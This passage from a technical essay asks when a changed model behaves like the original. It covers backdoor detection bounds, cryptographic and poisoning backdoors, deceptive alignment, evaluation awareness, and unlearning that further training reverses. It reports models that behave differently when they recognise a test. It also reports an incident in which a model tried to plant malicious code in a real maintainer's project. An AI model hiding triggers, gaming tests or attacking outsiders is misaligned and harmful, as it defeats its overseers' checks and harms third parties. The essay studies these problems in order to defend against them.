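where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}$. Their proof also bounds the constant. With a VC dimension of $d$, some method wins with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and no method can guarantee more than $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, except that guessing always achieves one half. If $d$ is 100 and the functions disagree on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 99.85% of games. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee more than 50.5%.

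Flexible classes favour the attacker. Suppose that $D$ consists of 1,000 equally likely inputs and that the class can label them in every possible way. The attacker chooses the original's 1,000 answers by tossing coins, and later flips the answer on the trigger. This changes the answer on only 0.1% of inputs, and the altered table of answers is just as likely to come from coin tosses as the original, so the defender cannot tell that anyone altered it.

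In less flexible classes, the answers on some inputs constrain the answers on others. The defender can use this to predict what the original function would have answered on the input they received:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs from $D$ and record the function's answers to them.
2. Use a learning method to predict the answer on the input in question from these examples alone.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
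4. Say "tails" if the function's actual answer differs from the vote.

When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 examples, and the chance that they include any input on which $f$ and $g$ disagree is at most 20%. In the other rounds, the examples are exactly what the original function would have produced, so the learner is in effect predicting the original's answer. With enough rounds, the rounds that include a disagreement are very unlikely to make up a quarter of the votes.

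The learner can also make ordinary mistakes. Christiano and colleagues use a learning method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that errs on at most a fraction $d/m$ of random inputs, where $m$ is one more than the number of examples. With 200,000 examples, this bound is 0.05% for $d = 100$. For $d$ equal to a million, it is about 5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. More examples would lower the bound, but the sample would then be more likely to include inputs on which the function has changed. The defender needs a sample large enough to learn from but small enough to miss the change, which exists only if $\varepsilon$ is well below $1/d$.

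The learner's error rate is an average over random inputs, so it applies to the trigger only because the referee drew the trigger at random. An attacker free to choose the trigger could look for an input on which the learner does badly.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence in which the defender draws a function at random from the class, strongly favouring functions close to the one they received, and checks whether the two agree on the input. This takes one draw and no learning from examples, whereas the voting method has to learn a new function many times. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. ARC researchers hope methods of this kind will need less computation in practice, since a defender could approximate the draw by slightly perturbing a network's weights.

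The theorem offers little assurance for large language models. If the VC dimension of a model with 8 billion parameters is about 8 billion, $\varepsilon$ has to be well below one in 8 billion for the theorem to apply. By the $3/n$ bound, testers would need 24 billion prompts without a disagreement just to show that $\varepsilon$ is at most one in 8 billion. ARC points out that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bounds imply, and a defence based on learning would benefit from this.

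The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time, so a real defender would need a faster substitute. The same paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some classes no fast defence works.

### A rare difference made of ordinary parts

A defender might instead look inside the function for a part that behaves unusually on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues include an example by Thomas Read in which this fails. It uses logical formulas, in which each variable is 0 or 1, $ab$ means "$a$ and $b$", and $a \vee b$ means "$a$ or $b$". With four variables, the two functions are

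$$f = x_4 x_3, \qquad g = \big((x_1 \vee x_4 x_2)\,x_2 \vee x_4 x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

There are only 16 possible inputs, so one can check them all. Each input in the table lists $x_1$ to $x_4$ in order.

| Input | $f$ | $g$ | Input | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0010 | 0 | 0 | 1010 | 0 | 0 |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 1011 | 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 1100 | 0 | 0 |
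| 0101 | 0 | 0 | 1101 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 | 0 | **1110** | **0** | **1** |
| 0111 | 1 | 1 | 1111 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas differ only on 1110. The same construction works for any number of variables $n$. The original function is $x_n x_{n-1}$. The changed formula starts with $x_1$ and then, for each $k$ from 2 to $n-1$, ORs the result so far with $x_n x_k$ and ANDs the outcome with $x_k$. The two functions disagree only on the input made of $n-1$ ones followed by a zero.

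With $n = 20$, this is one input out of 1,048,576. If a tester tries 10,000 inputs at random, the chance of finding it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.95\%.$$

Trying all 1,048,576 inputs in order would certainly find it, and a computer can do that almost instantly. But with 100 variables, trying every input at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

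Now suppose the tester has the trigger and can watch each gate, meaning each single "and" or "or" operation in the formula. A gate has two inputs, so it can receive four patterns: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The tester looks for a gate that receives a pattern it would almost never receive on random inputs, but finds none, because Read's example ensures that every gate in the changed formula receives every pattern with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs.

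The reason is that the rare signal shares its path with a common one. When $x_n = 1$, which happens half the time, the result after step $k$ is $x_k$, so it is 0 or 1 equally often. When $x_n = 0$, the result is 1 only if every variable from $x_1$ to $x_k$ is 1. On the trigger, the result stays 1 through all the steps, which produces the wrong answer. This whole sequence is rare, but the pattern each gate receives is not. In the later steps of a long formula, the three gates receive patterns that they would also receive on about 25%, 12.5% and 25% of random inputs.

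Rewriting the formula exposes it. The distributive law says that $(a \vee b)c$ equals $ac \vee bc$. If the tester multiplies out all the brackets this way and drops the redundant terms, the changed formula becomes

$$g = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_{n-1} \;\vee\; x_n x_{n-1}.$$

The second term is the original function, and the first is the addition, which equals 1 only if the first $n-1$ variables are all 1. For $n = 20$, this happens on one random input in 524,288, so a monitor that checked this term would catch the trigger and raise very few false alarms.

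The two versions of $g$ give the same output on every input, like the networks with rescaled weights in the first section, but an inspector can spot the rare part in only one of them. A search for unusual internal activity can therefore fail because of how a model organises its computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for logical formulas might begin by rewriting them. This will not always be practical, because multiplying out brackets can make a formula exponentially longer. Their suggestion also doesn't provide a similar procedure for neural networks.

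### Inputs that arrive by chance and inputs that someone chooses

Whether a one-in-a-million difference matters depends on how inputs reach the model. If a service receives 1,000 random inputs a day, the trigger for the 20-variable formula will appear about once every three years. For a digit reader or a small chatbot, that rate is negligible unless the consequences are severe.

The more messages a service handles, the harder it is to dismiss rare behaviours. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day without anyone looking for it.

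Testers can measure some rare behaviours without waiting for them to occur by chance. Liu and colleagues estimate how often a model gives an undesirable response to a fixed prompt, such as a toxic continuation of a story. With ordinary sampling, reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event may take around a million responses. Their method generates many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy unfinished responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drop some of the others. Each response carries a weight that corrects for the copying, so the estimate is unbiased.

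This works well when an unfinished response gives some sign of where it is heading. A trigger that works like a password gives no such sign, because a string that matches 19 of the trigger's 20 characters gets the same answer as one that matches none. The method also varies the responses to one prompt, whereas finding a trigger requires searching through prompts.

A trigger's rarity under $D$ gives no protection against an attacker who already knows the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells applicants advice on how to adjust a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model always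 approves them. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can change any classifier so that someone who can query both the original and the changed model, but lacks the secret key, would find it computationally infeasible to find even one input on which they differ.

The bank cannot protect itself by using a larger test or choosing the test questions more cleverly. Its risk depends on whether it can trust the company that trained the model.

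Attackers with less control over training are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. Their secret rule for which inputs count as triggers reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If training installs the rule, it has learned the rule from the examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. For the same reason, these attackers cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn.

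Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. One depended on a single secret position in the input, and the attacker's success at installing it rose with the defender's success at reconstructing it. The other was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, and both attacker and defender did no better than chance.

The proof does not cover Goldwasser and colleagues' attacks, which use other channels such as the randomness in training, or the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game, who picks the changed function directly. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor whose test found no disagreements does not have. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggers and want to work out the rule behind them.

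Two banks could run the same test on the same changed model, get the same clean result and reasonably reach different decisions. One fine-tuned the model itself, on data it wrote and checked, and mainly has to worry about customers triggering a rare failure by accident. The other bought the model from a supplier it doesn't know, and has to consider that someone may already know which inputs make it fail.

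### Triggers without an attacker

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an advanced AI system behaves cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is the fully cooperative model that developers hoped to get, $g$ is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input on which $g$ behaves uncooperatively. The training process takes the role of the attacker, and nobody has tampered with the model.

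The theorem seems at first to help the defender. ARC argues that if the two models disagreed on a share of inputs much larger than $1/\mathrm{VC}$, the disagreements would come up often during training, and training would correct them. The remaining disagreements would then be rare enough for the voting method to work. This argument assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

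Christiano and colleagues identify the random trigger as the flaw. In the game, the attacker must be able to insert a backdoor for whatever trigger the referee draws. A deceptive model doesn't have to work with a random trigger, because its trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The voting method also trains new models on the old model's answers. If ordinary training has already produced a deceptive model, training again in a similar way may produce more of them, and they could all give the same uncooperative answer. The vote would then match the model's output, and the defender would have no reason to reject it.

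ARC proposes several changes to the game that might bring it closer to the real problem. One would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another would limit how much computation the attacker can use. A third would let the defender see the computations the attacker used to produce the changed function, since developers can record and study the whole training run that produced their model.

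## Do test inputs stand for the inputs a model will meet in use?

The bank's bound of 0.06% applies only to the distribution its 5,000 test questions came from, and customers may ask other things. Let $D$ be the test distribution and $D'$ the distribution of inputs in use, with probabilities $p(x)$ and $p'(x)$. If no input is more than $w$ times as likely in use as in the test, then

$$d_{D'}(f,g) = \sum_x p'(x)\, m(f(x),g(x)) \;\le\; w \sum_x p(x)\, m(f(x),g(x)) = w\, d_D(f,g).$$

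Suppose mortgage questions make up 1% of the test but 20% of what customers ask, and the two models disagree only on mortgage questions. A disagreement rate of 0.06% on the test then becomes 1.2% in use. If customers also ask about cryptocurrency and the test never mentions it, no finite $w$ exists and the inequality gives no bound.

### Equal scores on familiar data

In the classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in chance details of training, such as the order of the examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentences similar to those used in training.

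McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs that swapped subject and object this way, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

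Later work suggests that the BERT copies had learned different strategies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The paper cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of weights where training error is low, separated by weights where it is higher.

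Some differences between training runs are only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another language task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on the whole distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore account for about 7% of the variance in test-set error for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

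A range from 0% to 66% is too wide to be noise, since accuracy on even 100 sentence pairs has a standard error of at most five points. But McCoy and colleagues compared accuracy, and copies with the same accuracy can still give different answers. Comparing the copies' answers might have revealed part of the split earlier, if the familiar data contained enough pairs with swapped roles.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

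Testing on a sample of real inputs is the obvious remedy for ordinary shift. It may fail if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that its behaviour depends on signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a paper also listed as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, analyses what a tester can conclude about such a model. The analysis uses four concepts:

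- An evaluation regime $E$ is a finite test procedure, such as a benchmark. It determines the finite set of exchanges $\mathcal{H}_E$ that the tester can observe.
- The evaluation signal $Z$ is any information available to the model that correlates with the regime. It could be a sentence announcing the test or just a typical way of formatting prompts.
- A hypothesis $\theta$ describes how the model would respond in every possible exchange, given the signal.
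- The indistinguishability set contains all the hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations under $E$ as the true one does.

The main theorem assumes that the tester observes only $\mathcal{H}_E$, that some hypotheses allow the model's responses to depend on the signal, and that at least two hypotheses agree throughout $\mathcal{H}_E$ but diverge elsewhere. It concludes that no behavioural test within the regime can tell those two hypotheses apart. If one describes a model that always behaves well and the other describes a model that behaves well only in tests, a perfect score is compatible with both.

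Almost all of this follows from the definitions. The third assumption is that there are two models that respond identically to everything the tester observes, and the proof shows that identical responses produce identical data. The conclusion doesn't depend on the signal, because it would also hold for a model that ignores the signal but differs from the other on one untested input. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and does not claim that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception.

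The signal allows the difference to be large. Two models could agree on every prompt in a test and disagree on the same prompts in use, because the full input includes the signs of a test as well as the prompt. Testing a million more prompts wouldn't help if they all carried those signs. If the signal is absent, testers who sample real inputs can use the $3/n$ bound.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are present in every test layout but in only half the layouts in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. A few test layouts without guardrails would have revealed the second agent's shortcut, but no number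 of additional layouts with guardrails could have.

Removing signs of a test also limits how far behaviour can diverge. A model can react to the regime $R$ (test or real use) only through what it observes. If the two regimes are equally likely beforehand, Santos-Grueiro shows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)},$$

where $V$ is the total variation distance between the model's responses in tests and in use. $I(Z;R)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the model's observations reveal about the regime. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when they reveal nothing, to 0.69, when they settle the matter. At 0.005, $V$ can be at most 0.1. From 0.5 upwards the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

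This bound is more useful than the theorem because it gives testers a quantity to reduce, $I(Z;R)$. That quantity is hard to measure, since a model may detect signs that the testers have missed.

Santos-Grueiro also examined a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, that answers with a "refuse" label when its instructions announce an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announce ordinary use. It gave the expected label on every held-out prompt when the announcement used the standard wording, but in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%) when the announcement was reworded.

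In most of those failures, the model didn't keep to the output format, giving neither label in 1,920 cases. In the other 960, it answered "refuse" 959 times, whether the wording announced an evaluation or ordinary use, so it no longer distinguished between the two. The experiment shows that a model can react to a fixed phrase, but not that this model recognised tests by their meaning or by subtle signs.

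### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve both problems, shift and recognition, by drawing its test inputs from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the previous model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
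3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to label bad behaviour in the replies, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
5. After release, measure the same behaviours in real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 categories of bad behaviour before looking at the rates after release. They also tested the method on earlier releases. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had provoked bad behaviour before, predicted it in seven of the 13.

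A much simpler forecast is that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. The simple forecast in effect assumes that the update is inert with respect to those behaviours, and in nine of the 20 categories the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, the simulation was closer in eight.

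The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Old conversations therefore represented new ones fairly well, but the environment was harder to reproduce.

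A simulation of one million conversations, like any random sample of that size, will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Past conversations also can't represent the uses people will invent for a new model's new abilities. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses how a user and a model might influence each other over a longer exchange.

Outside auditors rarely have access to such conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider can thus get a rough estimate, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

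### How well current models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues also measured how recognisable different kinds of tests are. They gave complete GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also checked how often GPT-5.2's reasoning, while it was working, mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

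| Source of the conversations | Detector's answer was "test" | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a new reply | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

For any yes-or-no detector, the difference between its two rates is a lower bound on the total variation distance between the two sets of conversations. The scheming tests are therefore at least 0.94 away from real use, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If $m$ lies between 0 and 1, the disagreement between two models can grow by as much as this distance from test to use, so agreement on such tests alone guarantees almost nothing about agreement in use.

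For the simulated conversations, the difference is only 0.0026. This is encouraging, but a better detector might find a larger difference. Recognition is also different from evaluation awareness. The detector mostly relied on obvious features such as exam-style questions, and a model can detect these without behaving any differently.

Models do seem to behave differently in some cases when they recognise a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, during one of the institute's hacking tests, tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

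In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outside target. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the attacks became rarer because later Anthropic models were better aligned or because they were better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while the later models did so much more often.

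A different suspicion can bias a test in the opposite direction, because a model that believes nobody is real might attack more readily than it would in use. In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted the attack in 32% of runs. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them anyway. Partly for this reason, AISI advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

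Further training can change how often a model suspects it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, describes one training run in which the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one. A changed model could therefore do better than the original on a safety test only because it recognises the test more often. Anyone who compares two models should report how often each one suspects a test.

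More realistic tests give better evidence about how a model will behave in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a test setting whose runs the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment data. A clean result in such a setting still covers only the tasks in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

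### What a claim of inertness should say about its inputs

Anyone who claims that a change is inert should say where the test inputs came from and which inputs were excluded. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers, people who had not agreed to the use of their data, and conversations with attached files, so their forecasts are most informative about the remaining conversations.

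The claim should also state when the inputs were collected. In the same study, rates of bad behaviour typically varied more during one model's time in use than between successive models. Changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this, but a sample from last spring could still misrepresent this autumn's users.

Each language needs a separate figure. If 2% of the bank's 5,000 test questions are in Spanish, that is only 100 questions. With no disagreements, the bound for Spanish speakers is about 3%, far weaker than the 0.06% for customers as a whole.

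For a model that uses tools, readers need to know whether the tools in the test were real, simulated or absent. Williams and colleagues tested a simulation of coding tools by asking a model to pick the real run from a pair. With a basic version, the model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original run, the matching code, records of past tool calls and read-only network services. That is close to the 50% expected if the model could not tell the runs apart.

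Task length matters because a model may answer a question correctly and then act against its answer. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with up to 16 added details indicating that the maintainer was a real person. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that an attack would cause real harm. When they let it continue its long task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 details, so a test made only of short questions would have missed the attacks.

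Finally, the claim should say how easily a detector can tell the test from real use, and how often each model's reasoning mentions a test. If the bank drew a new sample from its customers' chats, its claim might read:

> We drew 5,000 customer messages at random from chats in November 2026, 4,900 in English and 100 in Spanish. We excluded chats with attachments. Each model wrote one reply to each message, without access to account tools. We found no difference in the advice they gave. A detector labelled 6% of these test conversations and 5% of real ones as tests. Neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. We have not tested longer conversations or the account tool planned for January.

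## Can two models that behave alike come apart after further training?

The bank's claim describes two chatbots as they were in November 2026. When the bank adds its account tool in January, it will train the changed model again, and it wants the result to behave as the original would have after the same training. Comparing outputs can't establish this, because training adjusts a model's weights, and the size and direction of each adjustment depend on what the weights already are.

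### The same function with different weights

The two-weight network from the first section shows how this works. For positive inputs and weights its ReLU has no effect, so it computes $f(x) = abx$. Train it as before on a single example with input 1, now with any target $y$. Write $e = y - ab$ for the current error and $\eta$ for the step size. One step adds $\eta e b$ to $a$ and $\eta e a$ to $b$, so the output on that input goes from $ab$ to

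$$ab + \eta e\,(a^2 + b^2) + \eta^2 e^2 ab.$$

For small steps the last term hardly matters, and the speed of learning depends on $a^2 + b^2$. This sum is 2 in the original model, where both weights are 1, and 100.01 in the changed model, where they are 10 and 0.1, so the changed model starts out learning about 50 times as fast. That is why, with a target of 2 and a step size of 0.01, it reached the target in a single step, while the original needs more than 100 steps to come within 1%.

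This comparison does not hold at a larger step size, or learning rate. At 0.03, the original's output rises steadily to 1.18 over three steps, while the changed model's output swings to 4.0, then −2.0, then 9.9. A tester who compares how fast two models learn should therefore try several step sizes.

Two models with different weights can also learn different things from the same example. Suppose a network adds two such products, $f(x_1, x_2) = a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2$. In the original model, all four weights are 1. In the changed model, $a_2 = 10$ and $b_2 = 0.1$, and the other weights are still 1. Both models compute $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose we then train each model in very small steps on the input (1, 1) with target 4, until it outputs 4.

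| Input | Both models before training | Original after training | Changed model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.96 |

The original model spreads the correction evenly over both products. In the changed model, nearly all of it goes to the second product, whose weights respond faster. The two models gave the same output on every input before training, and both learned the example perfectly, but they now give different outputs on inputs that the training never included.

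*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Some researchers use these changes to move a network to equivalent weights from which it learns faster. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, notes that updates can vary dramatically between equivalent sets of weights.

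More training doesn't necessarily remove the difference. When training takes very small steps, $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant, at 0 in the original and 99.99 in the changed model. Zhao and colleagues describe a general version of this rule for networks with ReLU and similar operations.

### The oracle-matching experiment

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove an ability or a body of knowledge from a model. It is more common than rescaling weights by a factor of ten. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a model's behavior suggests that unlearning has fully succeeded.

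They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens of text, half English and half Korean. This is the original model. They also trained a network of the same design on one billion tokens of English alone, and called it the oracle because it behaves as a model should if it has never learned Korean. Then they trained two more models to imitate the oracle, using both English and Korean text:

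- The changed model started from the original's weights, so it knew Korean when the imitation began.
- The fresh student started from random weights.

In both cases, training minimised the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the oracle's, bringing it almost to zero. The changed model then responded to Korean text almost exactly like a model that had never been trained on Korean.

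Lee and colleagues then tested relearning, which means regaining a suppressed ability through a small amount of further training. They trained the changed model, the fresh student and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, and tested them every five steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001 and recorded the best result from any rate at each test.

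The changed model learned Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The changed model was ahead at every learning rate, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of rate.

An arithmetic version of the experiment gave the same result. The models had about 300 million parameters and trained on equations and short word problems mixed with English text. The original learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division problems. After the matching, during 500 steps of training on multiplication and division, the changed model regained those skills much faster than the oracle or the fresh student learned them.

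The fresh student makes the experiment convincing because it also matched the oracle only approximately, yet it relearned slowly. The imperfect match could have left some trace of Korean in the changed model's outputs, but that is unlikely to explain the gap in relearning speed. The two models had the same teacher and the same matching data, so the gap most likely comes from the weights they started from, with the matching having suppressed the original's Korean without erasing it.

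Suppressing a capability can take very little training. In a related test, Lee and colleagues used an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over possible answers to the unwanted questions. In a model that had trained for 1,000 steps, ten steps of MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction only from about 88% to 80%.

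### Starting again from damaged weights

Because the fresh student relearned slowly, Lee and colleagues tried suppressing the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a randomly initialised network to imitate the result. In most of their tests, this produced models that were much harder to retrain than the suppressed ones, and sometimes about as hard to retrain as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. It worked less well for multiplication and division when the unlearning method had also badly damaged addition and subtraction.

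Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It only partly destroys the suppressed model's weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. The damaged network then learns to imitate the suppressed model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A larger $\alpha$ makes the suppressed abilities slower to relearn, but the imitation training requires more compute.

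At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% as much compute. It needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires classifying all of it.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters. It slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but also lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data.

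These results make weight differences harder to interpret in an audit. For unlearning, a small change to the weights may be less safe than a large one, because a model that stays close to its old weights can keep what it was supposed to lose.

### Relearning in larger models

Lee and colleagues' main experiments used very small models, and the relearning data was exactly the material the models were supposed to have forgotten. A larger model might behave differently, and most people who fine-tune a chatbot have no interest in such material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on both points.

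The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They filtered documents related to biological weapons out of the training data for some models. They trained others on all the data and then applied circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous topics. The two safeguards performed about equally well in tests that used only prompts. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

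The models behaved differently after fine-tuning. When trained on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions stayed the same, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company could therefore remove this safeguard by accident while training on harmless text.

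O'Brien and colleagues compared scores rather than individual answers, so their models may have differed more before fine-tuning than Lee and colleagues' changed model and oracle did. Their experiment is weaker evidence about strict equivalence, but it is much closer to what companies do with open models.

Work from 2026 finds relearning in other models of this size and smaller. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examines 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A short round of further training raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 27 percentage points for one common method and by 30 for a variant of it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearned Llama 2 models quickly relearned facts about invented people, while a model retrained without those facts learned them more slowly. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but not to the retrained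 model's rate. The method in *BLADE* (2026) removed nearly all trace of the forgotten facts from a model's answers, but one pass of training on those facts partly reversed the unlearning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why further training can undo unlearning. It separates a model's activations into a few dominant directions, which account for most of the variation, and many minor ones. Existing unlearning methods mainly alter the dominant directions, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changes to the minor directions last longer, and a method that targets them reduced relearning substantially.

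Relearning also depends on the training data. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few forgotten or closely related examples fully restored the lost knowledge, but unrelated examples did not. "Related" was broad: training on forgotten material about computer security also restored knowledge of biology, and vice versa. The failure of unrelated examples seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' WikiText result, but they tested a different safeguard and probably used far more text.

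Some unlearning methods withstand further training better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two of them. On 60 questions about the other three, the model answered three correctly after 200 steps and nine after 1,000. This is encouraging, although someone who wants a particular topic back would train on that topic. The nine correct answers are also hard to interpret without comparing them with the score of a model that never learned the topics, which might have guessed some answers correctly.

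### Differences that nobody put there

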